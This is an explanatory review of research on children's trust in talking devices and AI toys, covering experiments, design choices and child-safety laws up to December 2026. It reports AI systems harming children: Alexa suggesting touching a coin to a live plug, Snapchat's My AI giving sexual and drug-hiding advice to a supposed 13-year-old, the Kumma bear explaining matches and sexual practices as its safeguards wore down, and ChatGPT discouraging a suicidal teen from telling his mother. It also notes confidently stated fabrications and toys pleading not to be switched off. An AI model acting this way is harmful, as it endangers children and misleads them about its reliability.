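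Adults' choices fitted the full model best. The choices of 4-year-olds fitted a version that tracked accuracy but not self-knowledge, and 3-year-olds showed only limited signs of tracking accuracy. It is still unsettled when children begin to use calibration. Gelpí and colleagues cite experiments in which 4-year-olds were willing to believe someone who had earlier admitted ignorance but not someone who had been confidently wrong.

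Li, Song and colleagues write that most public chatbots sound confident by default, even when they make things up. If a chatbot always sounds sure, its tone doesn't help listeners judge whether it is right, and they do best to ignore the tone. Adults can work this out from a few confident mistakes, if they notice them, but a young child may keep treating the tone as evidence that the chatbot is right.

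### Holding back and reading minds

A child may know that an answer is wrong and still not act on that knowledge. Jaswal, Pérez-Edgar and colleagues (2014), in *Can't stop believing*, tested 58 children aged two and a half to three and a half. Each child watched a simple event with an adult, who then contradicted the child's account of it. The children who kept deferring to the adult did worse on a test of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a habitual response. Jaswal and colleagues argue that believing is the habitual response and that doubting takes effort.

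This evidence is a correlation in a small group of very young children, so something else, such as language ability, could affect both measures. But it fits the results for Tenney's distracted adults, and it may also fit the younger children who split evenly between the hesitant woman and the confident one. Most of those children remembered who had been right, so forgetting can't explain their choices. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues suggest that the children either didn't realise that a good record is better evidence than a confident manner, or realised it but couldn't help being swayed by the manner.

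Theory of mind helps children judge human informants. A 5-year-old will believe a person who has looked inside a box over one who hasn't, even if the one who looked has been wrong before. Children in the Milan guessing game who did better on theory-of-mind tests tended to trust their partners less, although age may account for much of that link.

A child who is good at detecting ignorance and deceit in people may find no sign of either in a chatbot's error, because the chatbot isn't wrong from failing to look at something or wanting to trick somebody. She may also apply what she knows about people to devices, where it doesn't hold. Researchers adapted a standard theory-of-mind test to talking AI devices and found that adults understood that two devices, unlike two people, may share "beliefs". Children aged 3 to 8 treated the two devices like two people, and by age 5 they expected each to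 keep its own belief. A child who thinks this way might ask the speaker in the kitchen and then the one in her bedroom, hear the same wrong answer twice, and treat the second as independent confirmation.

### Where the answers come from

That mistake comes partly from how children understand minds and partly from how they understand machines. To know that two speakers of the same brand aren't independent, a child has to know that both get their answers from the same place. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues cite Zheng Yan's studies of children's ideas of the internet, published between 2005 and 2009, when they say that children older than 10 have a more complex theory of the internet and the devices that use it. For this reason, they extended their experiment on honest smart speakers to age 12.

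A younger child who thinks a speaker simply knows things has no reason to wonder whether it got its answer from a bad webpage. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues cite research in which some children credited search engines with knowing nearly everything. When a speaker has no answer, young children tend to get frustrated and rephrase the question, while older ones more readily change the subject. The younger children may think that the device has the answer and just hasn't understood them. Scripted speakers often do have an answer that they give only when the question is worded differently, so rephrasing can make sense.

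Webpages are nearly as hard for children to understand. Many elementary schoolers think that information on the internet is generally accurate and that a website's appearance shows whether it is credible, according to the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Why Children Are Susceptible to Online Misinformation* (2024). In a British survey of children of about this age, only 3% correctly identified each of six news stories as real or fake. Flipping a coin for each story would get all six right 1.6% of the time.

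This explanation is plausible but has less direct support than the others. Yan's work predates smart speakers and chatbots, and it is about what children understand, not whether understanding helps them catch errors. Many adults who distrust a chatbot's answer would also struggle to explain how the chatbot produced it. Knowing that chatbots make things up may help a child more than knowing how they work. But most of the children in the Uppsala experiment knew that ChatGPT could make mistakes, and they still used it for about two-thirds of the factual questions.

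### Do wrong answers stick?

If a child misses a device's error, the resulting false belief may be hard to correct later. The psychologist Celeste Kidd and the AI researcher Abeba Birhane made this argument about people of all ages in the journal *Science* in 2023. They reasoned that people ask a question when they are uncertain, which is when they are most open to a new idea. An answer removes the uncertainty whether or not it is correct, so people become less curious and pay less attention to later evidence. They also form stronger beliefs when the source seems confident and knowledgeable.

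Kidd and Birhane argue that generative AI has all the features that make a belief hard to change. It answers people when they are uncertain, and it does so fluently, without pausing or saying "I think" as an unsure person does. Companies are building the same models into search engines and phones, so people may see the same error repeatedly, and repetition strengthens a false belief even in people who know better. Kidd and Birhane consider children especially vulnerable because they know less and are more inclined to see technology as human, and they call research on children a priority.

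Experiments support the separate steps, but they come from research on human learning, not on children who used AI. Kidd and Birhane did not test the whole chain. Kidd has since worked on parts of it. *The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, found that middle-schoolers who used ChatGPT for a science task failed to regulate their own inquiry. For instance, they did not ask further questions when they needed to. This supports the claim that an answer can end a child's curiosity too early, but it doesn't show how long a wrong belief lasts.

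Orticio, Kidd and colleagues cite mixed evidence on how children respond to false claims. Preschoolers who see for themselves that a claim conflicts with the facts rarely look for more evidence and struggle to disregard the claim. But children stop endorsing a claim when a later check proves it wrong, and in the team's own experiments, children who had heard false statements checked the next claim more thoroughly.

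Other research suggests that AI can weaken beliefs as well as reinforce them. In an experiment reported in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), talking with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, whether they thought they were talking to a machine or a person. The quality of the arguments seems to have mattered more than who people thought was making them. If that also holds for children, a well-explained correction might undo a chatbot's error. But people who believe in a conspiracy theory have usually heard objections to it, while a child who has just learned a wrong fact about whales may never hear it corrected.

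Kidd and Birhane's claim also depends on a comparison with other sources, and children can pick up stubborn false beliefs from parents, friends and books too. To test whether AI is worse, researchers would have to give children the same false claim from a confident chatbot, a confident adult and a hesitant adult, correct it in the same way a day later, and ask again after a month. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to worry about errors that nobody corrects, but there is little basis for saying that children's beliefs from chatbots are unusually hard to change.

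### Older children see less of a person and believe more

All these explanations predict that children should get better with age at doubting a device when it is wrong, because they know more, have more self-control and understand more about the internet. Yet they also come to rely on devices more. According to Hoehl, Krenn and Vincze's *Honest machines?*, as children grow older, a machine's eyes, gestures and friendly voice have less effect on whether children learn from it, but children trust it more as a source of information.

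Experience may drive both changes. Hoehl and colleagues cite a study of 4- to 7-year-olds in which those with more experience of robots credited them with more intelligence and fewer psychological qualities. Children who no longer see a robot as somebody may start to treat it like a reference book. Hoehl and colleagues also cite an experiment in which adults rated AI as less competent but still followed its advice.

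This account doesn't contradict the developmental explanations, because older children could notice a larger share of errors and still believe a larger number of them. Suppose the invented device is wrong one time in five. A 5-year-old asks it 10 questions, gets 2 wrong answers and notices a quarter of them, so she misses 1.5 on average. At 11, she asks it 40 questions, gets 8 wrong answers and notices half, so she misses 4. She also picks up many more true beliefs from it at 11.

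Hoehl and colleagues dispute the idea that small children are helpless, stressing how early children start to track who has been right. By about age 4, most children judge both people and machines by how accurate they have been.

Hoehl and colleagues also warn that some differences between age groups may not be developmental, because children and adults tested in the same year grew up with different devices. The 4-year-olds who preferred to ask a man on a video call in 2015 were born before smart speakers went on sale, and 4-year-olds today may have talked to one since they learned to speak. To separate the effects of age and generation, researchers would have to follow children born in different years as they grow up.

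## Design choices that raise or correct children's trust

Designers decide how a device sounds, what it tells a child about itself, how sure it seems and whether it ever refers the child to an adult. Researchers have tested several of these choices with children, mostly using robots, and have usually measured whether trust rose or fell. A fall in trust is an improvement only if the child trusted the device too much, so these measurements alone don't show which design is better.

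### Warmth, names and claimed feelings

In *I am here for you* (2025), more than 280 adolescents rated two styles of chatbot. The "relational" style was warm and personal, while the "transparent" style made it clearer that the speaker was a machine. The adolescents felt closer to the relational chatbot (average rating 3.62 vs. 2.83), found it more humanlike (4.03 vs. 3.30) and trusted it more (3.95 vs. 3.64). They found the two about equally helpful.

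Style had by far its largest effect on closeness. Once the researchers had allowed for factors such as age and gender, it accounted for about 25% of the remaining variation in closeness but only 2% in trust. A warm manner seems to increase teenagers' fondness for a chatbot much more than their trust in it. This agrees with the studies of younger children and robots that talked about feelings.

What adults call the device may matter less. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, describe an earlier experiment in which researchers introduced a robot to some children as a friend and to others as a machine. Both groups attributed about the same amount of thought and emotion to it, though they differed subtly in how they looked at it.

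None of these experiments varied the voice alone. A voice may also seem capable because the device understands the speaker. In *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?*, people who used voice assistants in their first language rated Alexa 4.03 out of 5 for being right, while those who used them in another language rated it 3.00. The researchers suspect that Alexa had trouble with accents, but the second group had only eight people.

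Children may believe a robot has feelings even if it never claims to have any. In van Straten and colleagues' experiment, Nao made no such claim, but children who heard nothing to the contrary still gave it an average of 3.53 out of 5 on statements such as "Nao can be happy and angry" and "Nao can think for itself".

### Telling children that a robot has no mind

The experiment tested whether an adult could correct this impression. At six Dutch primary schools, 144 children aged 8 and 9 each spent about 12 minutes with Nao, which made small talk, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside them and interrupted each session 14 times. She explained to half of the children what Nao lacked, for example that robots have no favourite things and that Nao doesn't care if it loses a game. With the other children, she talked about something unrelated to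 the robot, such as the creatures in fairy tales.

She also demonstrated some of this. When Nao asked which of two foods the child liked best, she had the child name a third, and Nao couldn't respond properly. Later she turned Nao to face the wrong way, and it went on talking as before. Afterwards a second researcher asked the children to rate statements from 1 ("does not apply at all") to 5 ("applies completely").

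| What the statements described | After unrelated remarks | After remarks about what Nao lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Nao can think, choose and feel | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| Being with Nao felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| Nao is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| Closeness to Nao | 3.89 | 3.75 |
| Trust in Nao | 4.33 | 3.89 |

All the differences except the one for closeness were statistically significant. The largest drop partly measures memory, because the statements about thinking and feeling closely matched what the experimenter had just said. On a second, differently worded scale of human likeness, the average fell less, from 3.53 to 2.22. Children also placed Nao on a line from 1 (a person) to 9 (a machine), and those who heard the corrections put it at 6.0 on average, near the middle.

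The trust questions asked whether Nao was honest and could keep a secret, so they measured social trust. The experiment doesn't show whether the children would have believed Nao any less about the name of an object. Trust was a little over half a standard deviation lower among the children who heard the corrections. Their ratings also varied nearly twice as much, which suggests that some lost a good deal of trust and others lost little. The more doubtful children had better judgment about secrets, because the research assistant controlling Nao was in the room and could have heard whatever a child told it.

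Earlier attempts to correct children's beliefs about robots had failed. Children who saw how a robot was programmed still believed it had feelings and free will, and children who controlled one themselves still felt it was a companion. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that these lessons explained only how robots work, and that children see no contradiction between a machine being built by people and having a mind. If so, designers have to directly address the belief that robots have minds.

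At home, an adult usually won't be there to interrupt, so it matters whether the device can make the correction itself. In *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot that either told them it was a machine without human mental abilities or did not. The children who were told felt less close to the robot and trusted it less. The 2020 experiment had about half as many children, and its figures are compatible with a modest fall in closeness, so the two results may not conflict.

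According to the 2023 analysis, both effects came about partly because the children saw the robot as less human. But in another experiment, with 168 children aged 7 to 10, Van Straten, Peter and Kühne let some of the children see that a person was operating Nao. These children thought the robot less human and less independent than the others did, but they trusted it as much and felt as close to it. Knowing that an adult chooses a robot's words may give a child a new reason to trust it, which could offset any trust lost because the robot seems less human.

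Makers of AI toys couldn't reuse the Dutch script, in which the experimenter told children that Nao could say only what was already in its computer. That is true of a scripted robot, but a toy that runs on a chatbot would have easily handled an unexpected food. The demonstrations showed children directly what Nao lacked, and it is hard to think of an equally simple demonstration for a chatbot.

### Saying "I'm not sure" and naming the source

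A child who knows that a toy has no feelings still can't tell which of its answers are wrong. A device could help her by sounding unsure when it is likely to be wrong. Ozturk and colleagues cite research in which learners adopted a chatbot's wrong answers less often when it expressed uncertainty.

Judging a chatbot that hedges also requires counting the right answers that learners reject. Suppose a chatbot gets 16 of 20 answers right and always sounds sure. A child who believes everything ends up with 16 true beliefs and 4 false ones. If the chatbot instead hedges on 5 answers, 3 of which are wrong, and the child ignores those 5, she ends up with 14 true beliefs and 1 false one. If it hedged on 5 answers at random, she would end up with 12 true beliefs and 3 false ones on average, losing 4 true beliefs to avoid 1 false one. If it hedged on every answer, she could not tell which ones to doubt.

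Designers can't assume that modest wording lowers young children's trust, since children under about 8 tended to prefer an invented answer to "I don't know". An apology may even have improved 6- and 7-year-olds' view of a failing robot.

Naming the source of an answer gives children another way to judge it. *Learning Affects Trust* (Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues, 2022) reports on workshops in which children aged 11 to 17 and their parents programmed Alexa. In about a quarter of the written answers, participants said that the programming had changed their trust in voice assistants, most often because of what they had learned about where the assistants get their information. The researchers therefore recommend that assistants reveal their sources.

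This evidence is about a lesson, though, and a smart speaker that adds "according to an encyclopedia" might have much less effect. The child also has to know something about the source. A website's name may reassure a younger child even when the site is unreliable.

### Teaching children how assistants work

Two days of Zoom workshops with 49 children and parents from eight countries didn't make the children more sceptical of voice assistants overall. Participants did programming on the first day and discussed technology's effects on society on the second. After the programming, children rated Alexa's correctness at 4.04 out of 5 and parents rated it at 3.63. After the second day, children thought voice assistants were right more often than they had after the first.

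The changes were small and came from about 20 children, and no comparison group took a different course. Before, during and after the workshops, both generations trusted Google, Alexa and newspapers more than parents and friends to give correct information. That may be sensible for many facts, so a further rise in trust needn't be a mistake. The researchers didn't measure how often Alexa was right, so it is unclear whether the lessons brought the children's trust closer to Alexa's actual reliability.

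In an earlier five-day course, described in *Alexa, Can I Program You?*, Van Brummelen, Tabunshchyk and Heng (2021) taught 47 American students aged 11 to 18. Afterwards, the students rated Alexa as more intelligent (6.0 out of 7, up from 5.6) and felt closer to it (3.5, up from 3.0). Their ratings of its trustworthiness, 5.3 at the start, didn't change reliably. Students who found Alexa friendlier also tended to find it more trustworthy.

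Other lessons have made children more doubtful. Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues cite a robotics course in which 9- to 12-year-olds trusted robots less after a unit on how robots affect society. Ozturk and colleagues cite work by Stefania Druga and Amy Ko, in which children who trained their own AI models became more sceptical of what devices can do and gave more credit to the people who program the devices.

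The type of activity may explain some of the difference. A child who programs Alexa to answer a question can hear it answer correctly, while a child who trains a model from examples is likely to see it make mistakes. No experiment has compared the two activities directly, but this explanation fits the results of studies in which researchers deliberately showed children mistakes.

### Practice with obvious mistakes

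Orticio and colleagues tested whether children check a new claim more carefully after coming across errors. In the first experiment, 60 children aged 4 to 6 listened to 12 statements about animals from an e-book and judged each one right or wrong. Half of the children heard only true statements. The other half heard four that were plainly false, including one that zebras have red and green stripes, while the pictures showed the truth.

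The e-book then claimed that all zorpies, a kind of alien, had exactly three eyes. The screen showed 20 zorpies in dark glasses. A child could tap one to see its eyes, then accept the claim, reject it or check another. Children who had heard only true statements checked 2.17 zorpies on average, and those who had heard false ones checked 6.63. Some children who checked all 20 raised the second average, and the typical difference was nearer to one zorpie. But the result held with each child's count capped at eight.

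In the second experiment, 62 children aged 4 to 7 heard statements that seemed to come from separate search results, each in a different voice. Between 0% and 80% of the statements were false. The more false statements children heard, the more zorpies they checked, and this effect was clearest among the older children. They had become warier of the search results as a whole, even though no single speaker had made all the false statements.

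The claim that all 20 zorpies had three eyes was true, so the extra checking gained the children nothing. But if two of the zorpies hadn't had three eyes, checking seven at random instead of two would have raised a child's chance of finding one of them from about 19% to about 59%. The errors also didn't make the children reject everything. In the first experiment, 95% eventually accepted the claim.

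Orticio and colleagues conclude that platforms that remove every error may leave children too trusting. They suggest letting children practise where they can spot mistakes and check them. The experiments are good evidence that errors prompt checking within a few minutes in the same game, but they don't show that the habit lasts. The researchers note that in adults, training against misinformation can wear off within 48 hours unless it is reinforced. The errors also came from an e-book and simulated search results, not a talking device. Each check took one tap, whereas a child who doubts a smart speaker has to think of another source and find it.

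A toy that made deliberate mistakes to keep children alert would be less reliable. Deliberate mistakes fit better in a lesson, where an adult can point out afterwards what was wrong. Lupetti and Van Mechelen (2022) pursue a similar idea with a robot that deceives children in *Promoting Children's Critical Thinking Towards Robotics through Robot Deception*.

### Chatbots that children design themselves

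Ozturk and colleagues built hidden errors into LUMI, the tool that their 115 learners used to make chatbots. A second AI model graded each learner's instructions for clarity, detail and coherence. If the instructions were vague, LUMI rewrote the chatbot's replies to be fluent but wrong. Learners could compare two models' answers side by side or ask another model to check a reply. Each reply came with a bar showing the model's confidence, separate from how confident the reply sounded.

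The learners set their chatbot's confidence and transparency to low (1), medium (2) or high (3), starting from medium. A chatbot with high confidence gave answers without hedging, and one with high transparency volunteered its limits and sources. These were the average final settings:

| School level | Chatbots | Confidence | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary, second and third grade | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
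| Middle school, ages 10 to 13 | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| High school, ages 14 to 18 | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

The younger learners seem to have wanted a chatbot that sounded sure, and the older ones one that admitted its limits. But only 15 high school students made chatbots, working online over six weeks, while the middle school students attended a two-day camp and the elementary pupils used a simpler version in their reading lessons. Any of these differences could have affected the settings, and Ozturk and colleagues treat the age pattern as a hypothesis.

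Some middle school students made their chatbots sound confident as a joke. Of the 34 chatbots they built for fun, 10 gave wrong answers or nonsense on purpose. One student turned confidence "way up" on a chatbot that was always wrong, but chose medium for a school chatbot so that it would accept correction. This student clearly understood that a confident tone is not evidence of accuracy. But jokes can't explain why middle school students also set higher confidence than high school students on chatbots for schoolwork (2.69 against 2.13).

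After the course, the middle and high school students rated themselves as more aware of AI's made-up answers than before. Yet many had built chatbots that sounded very sure. Ozturk and colleagues conclude that teaching children that AI can be wrong may not be enough to make them want it to show uncertainty. A company that followed children's preferences would probably make a product that sounds more confident.

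One high school student found that a chatbot set to high confidence and assertiveness kept its answer when corrected, while medium settings made it change its answer. Medium settings are better when the child is right, but a chatbot that changes its answer easily will also agree with a child who is wrong, which may make her surer of her mistake.

### The empathy gap

These changes all concern what a child believes about a device, but Nomisha Kurian, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, argued in 2024 that chatbots also fail to understand children. She says that because chatbots learn statistical patterns in language, they can imitate sympathy but handle emotional and unpredictable talk badly, a problem she calls an "empathy gap". It affects children more often than adults because children's phrasing is unusual or ambiguous, they confide more readily, and they are more likely to treat a chatbot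 as human.

The University of Cambridge's *AI chatbots have shown they have an empathy gap* describes cases from a researcher's study. In 2021, Alexa told a 10-year-old to touch a coin to a live electrical plug. Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, gave sexual advice and tips on hiding alcohol and drugs to adult researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl.

Kurian chose these cases because something went wrong, so they show that serious failures happen but not how often. They also have different causes. The advice about the plug came from a failure to recognise danger, and a good content filter could have blocked it without understanding feelings. The toy Gabbo's cheerful reply to a sad three-year-old is closer to the problem Kurian describes, though the toy had misheard. Chatbots have improved a great deal since 2024, and some of the gap may have closed for children who can type clearly.

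Kurian proposes 28 questions for companies, schools, parents and policymakers to ask about a chatbot. These include how well it interprets children's speech, whether it has filters and built-in monitoring, and whether it encourages children to take sensitive matters to a responsible adult. She wants developers to work with teachers, child safety experts and children from the start, since small children can't be relied on to report bad experiences afterwards.

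#### Sending a child to an adult

Of these proposals, steering a child to an adult relates most directly to trust, because it involves telling her that the device is the wrong place for her question. It would be most useful for questions about other people, which the Swedish children readily asked ChatGPT.

Advice to talk to an adult may fail with the children who need it most. Kurian cites research in which children disclosed more about their mental health to a friendly-looking robot than to an adult. A child who chose the robot because it wasn't an adult might stop talking when it sends her to one, and some children are troubled by the adult they would turn to. Researchers could test this by recording whether children who get this advice then tell anyone. A chatbot that answers kindly and then suggests a particular person, such as a teacher or a grandmother, might work better than one that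 only declines to help.

### Would less warmth mean less learning?

If designers make devices plainer to keep children from trusting them too much, children may also enjoy them less and learn less from them. Kurian partly agrees, saying that a chatbot that sounds human can be more engaging and easier to understand, though a child may then struggle to see that it can't form a real emotional bond. Van Straten and colleagues quote two ethicists who argue that a robot can't promote children's welfare effectively without some bonding. Other researchers object that such bonds rest on deception and may harm children's friendships.

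The best evidence for the objection is the small preschool experiment with the storytelling robot, in which the children who copied it more did better on vocabulary. The adolescents who rated two chatbot styles liked the warm one better but found both about equally helpful, which suggests that a plainer style reduces liking more than usefulness, at least at that age. But helpfulness ratings don't measure learning, and a child bored by a plain tutor may stop using it.

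A robot can also be warm while being honest that it is a machine. The Dutch children who heard 14 times that Nao was only a machine still rated their closeness to it at 3.75 out of 5. Nao had behaved in the same friendly way with every child. A designer could keep the games, stories and patience and drop only the claims to have feelings. To find out whether children learn as much from such a robot, researchers would have to teach the same lesson with both versions over several weeks and test the children at the end.

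### What makers do now

The best-documented safeguards came after something had gone wrong. Amazon and Snap both introduced safety measures after the cases that Kurian describes, and she criticizes companies for correcting themselves only after putting children at risk. Announcing a fix doesn't show that it works. To check, an outside tester would have to ask the same dangerous question many times, in the words a 10-year-old would use, and count the bad replies.

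Common Sense Media has done something similar for AI toys, and its testers received many unsuitable replies despite the filters. Filters can also be too strict, as Gabbo's stiff reply to "I love you" suggests.

Makers can also write instructions for the chatbot inside a toy, such as to be gentle or to stay on certain subjects, but the chatbot may not follow them reliably. Ozturk and colleagues used an AI model to grade the replies of 61 student chatbots in LUMI, and found that 45% fitted the purpose the student had written and 62% fitted the rules. These figures are only a rough guide to toys, because professional developers write better instructions than 12-year-olds and don't rely on instructions alone, and LUMI's deliberate errors may have lowered the scores.

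Independent tests of children's products have concentrated on harmful content. They provide much less evidence on whether a toy corrects a child who thinks it has feelings, hedges on answers it is likely to get wrong, or gets a worried child to talk to someone. Hoehl and colleagues concluded in 2024 that researchers still needed to understand when overtrust arises and how to reduce it. Most experiments since then have lasted a single session, so they don't yet show whether a toy's honesty on the first day still affects what a child believes after a month.

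## Laws and rules for devices that talk to children

Lawmakers have begun to restrict how companies' devices talk to children. They have limited what companies may do with children's recordings, what a device may discuss, whether it may exploit a child's age, how it must behave in a conversation, and whether anyone may sell it. No law regulates a child's trust directly, and research on trust supports some of these limits much better than others.

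The main rules stood like this in early December 2026:

| Rule | Place | What it mainly acts on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | United States | Data | In force; stricter rules since April 2026 |
| Children's Code | United Kingdom | Data, design | In force |
| AI Act, Article 5 | European Union | Manipulation | In force since February 2025 |
| SB 243 | California | Content, design | In force |
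| SB 1119 | California | Content, design | Signed in September 2026 |
| Chatbot law for minors | New York | Design | Signed in October 2026 |
| SB 867 | California | Sale of toys | Signed in September 2026; ends 1 January 2031 |
| AI toy moratorium | New York | Sale of toys | Signed in November 2026; starts in February 2027 |

### The bear that explained matches

Supporters of the newest laws often point to Kumma, a talking teddy bear from FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, tested it and three other AI toys in 2025. *SB 867* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the results at length.

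Kumma, an AI toy bear, told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. When one of them asked how to light a match, the bear said matches were for grown-ups, then explained how to hold and strike one. When a tester mentioned kink, Kumma listed several kinds, including practices the tester hadn't named, and asked which would be the most fun to explore. *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026) reports that the safeguards held at first but broke down as the conversation went on.

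The testers were adults trying to make the toys fail, and few four-year-olds would ask a bear about kink, but a child might well ask how to light a match. Kumma's answer to that question was roughly correct, so a child who judged the bear's reliability perfectly would have been in just as much danger. Although calibrated trust protects children from false answers, it doesn't protect them from accurate information that they shouldn't have.

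After PIRG published its findings, FoloToy withdrew its Kumma bear and ran a safety audit, and OpenAI suspended the company's access to its models. FoloToy put the bear back on sale within weeks. Hinduja takes the episode as evidence that outside scrutiny makes toys safer. The scrutiny did change FoloToy's behaviour, but Common Sense Media's testers still got many unsuitable replies from three other toys in 2026.

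### Recordings and consent

Mattel released an earlier talking doll, Hello Barbie, in 2015. It recorded a child while she pressed its belt buckle, sent a transcript over the internet and replied with one of thousands of scripted lines. It could also bring up something the child had told it weeks before. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, privacy concerns led to the doll's withdrawal.

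The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires companies that run online services for children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information, including voice recordings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, tightened its rules in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply. Companies may no longer keep children's information indefinitely, and they generally need separate consent before sharing it with other firms.

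In the best-known case about a talking device, the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon in May 2023 of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings for years and failing to delete everything when parents asked. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million, delete certain data and stop using it to train its algorithms. Children speak differently from adults, so Amazon could use the recordings to teach Alexa to understand children better, which gave it a reason to keep them after Alexa had answered a child's request.

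Britain's Children's Code, written by the data protection regulator, covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use, including connected toys. Under the code, companies should set privacy to high by default and should not nudge children into giving up more data. California replaced its own version of the code with AB 226 in September 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the replacement as similar but stricter.

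These rules address one consequence of social trust. A child who feels close to a device tells it things without thinking about who else receives them. Research suggests that young children can't protect their own privacy, since those under about 11 gave it little thought, and this is a good reason to leave the decision to an adult. But a consent form may not be enough, because even the Cambridge researchers found many toys' privacy practices unclear. COPPA's protection also stops at 13, and teenagers confide in chatbots too.

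Data rules don't address whether children believe what a device tells them. Even if Amazon had deleted every recording on time, Alexa could still have told a 10-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug.

### What a device may talk about

California passed its first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a second bill that year, AB 1064, which had more substantial limits, according to the US privacy group EPIC. SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or directly telling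 the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

Kumma might have passed the sexual part of this test. The stuffed bear produces no images, and although it described sexual practices and asked which would be fun, it didn't directly tell anyone to try one. The law doesn't address matches. A rule that lists forbidden content can cover only what its drafters thought of, and a generative chatbot can say things they didn't anticipate.

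California's SB 1119 is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT about his depression. The Assembly committee quotes a transcript in which the chatbot advised him against telling his mother about his pain. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law requires built-in mental health resources, safety plans and time limits for minors. An operator whose chatbot detects a threat of self-harm must alert the parents. OpenAI supported the bill, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools".

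The duty to alert parents addresses the most dangerous form of misplaced social trust, in which a child relies on a device for help that only a person can give. Parents learn of the danger even if the child ignores the device's advice to talk to somebody. But some children choose a machine because it isn't an adult, and a teenager who learns that a chatbot reports to her mother may stop telling it anything or switch to a service that ignores the law. Nobody has measured how often this happens. A duty limited to threats of self-harm would discourage fewer children from confiding than one that also covered quarrels and crushes.

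None of these duties concerns ordinary wrong answers, although the main problem with children's competence trust is that they miss errors. A toy may, for example, confidently tell a six-year-old how many leaves there are in the world. Legislators would have trouble writing a rule against this because every chatbot makes mistakes. They could require devices to admit what they don't know, but that may not help children under about 8, who tended to prefer an invented answer.

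In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media and search companies to protect children from harmful content. A chatbot that talks only to its owner, like one in a toy, can fall outside the act. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would not cover content that is legal but dangerous to children, such as instructions for lighting a match.

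### Exploiting a child's age

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to addressing the common worry that a toy might use a child's trust against her. It prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The European Parliament's example for the public is a voice-activated toy that encourages dangerous behaviour in children. The prohibition applies only if the system substantially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company can break the rule without intending the distortion. The largest fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

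These conditions are hard to meet together. Kumma's instructions could have led to significant harm, but the bear was answering a question, and a regulator would have to show that it exploited the child's age and distorted her behaviour. A toy that begs a four-year-old not to switch it off exploits her age more clearly, but the harm each time is small. Ofcom's concern about companion chatbots is that a long series of harmless replies might gradually change how a child handles her friendships. This fits the article worst, because a regulator would have to add up the effects of months of conversation and show that the total harm was significant.

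Research partly supports the ban. The ban concerns behaviour, but the talking doll in Randi Williams and her colleagues' study swayed children's moral judgments much more than their obedience. The evidence doesn't show that manipulative toys are common, but prohibiting them is reasonable even if they are rare, since nobody needs a toy that manipulates children.

The EU has also adopted a new toy safety regulation, which will apply from 2030. It will require makers of digital toys to consider risks to children's mental health as well as their physical health.

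### Reminders, time limits and simulated relationships

Design rules govern how a device behaves, whatever the subject of the conversation. SB 243 requires operators to tell minors that they are talking to AI. If a conversation continues, the chatbot must remind the minor at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break.

The Dutch children changed their minds about Nao after 14 corrections in about 12 minutes, whereas California's rule requires one reminder every three hours. If the count restarts with each conversation, a girl who talks to a chatbot for 40 minutes a day will never get that reminder, even after more than 240 hours in a year. The first disclosure also tells most children something they already know, but many are wrong about whether a machine can have feelings.

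SB 1119's time limits are a stronger measure that could reduce attachment, though whether a child benefits depends on what she does instead. The tests of Kumma give another reason for the limits, because if safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, shorter conversations are safer even for a child who isn't attached to the toy.

The law also requires independent child safety audits. This is the design duty with the clearest practical support, because outsiders discovered failures in Kumma that its makers evidently had not prevented. Auditors would need to hold long conversations in children's own words, because a list of single questions would probably have missed some of Kumma's failures. According to WilmerHale, a child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parent, can sue under SB 1119. Only state agencies or the attorney general can enforce the other California bills on AI and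 privacy that the firm reviewed.

New York's chatbot law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026, regulates design most directly. According to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, the bill that lawmakers passed in June required companies to check users' ages and prohibited features for minors that simulate emotional relationships or promote harmful behaviour. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the attorney general has final authority over enforcement and writes the rules on how companies verify age. Fines can reach $25,000 per violation.

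A ban on simulated relationships, such as New York's, targets social trust. Since a warm style affected adolescents' closeness to a chatbot much more than their trust in it, the ban should reduce children's fondness for a device more than their belief in what it says. It needn't spoil the conversation, because the Dutch children stayed fond of Nao despite the corrections. It will be hard to decide which friendly remarks count as simulating a relationship, since even a polite phrase like "I'm glad you told me" implies a feeling.

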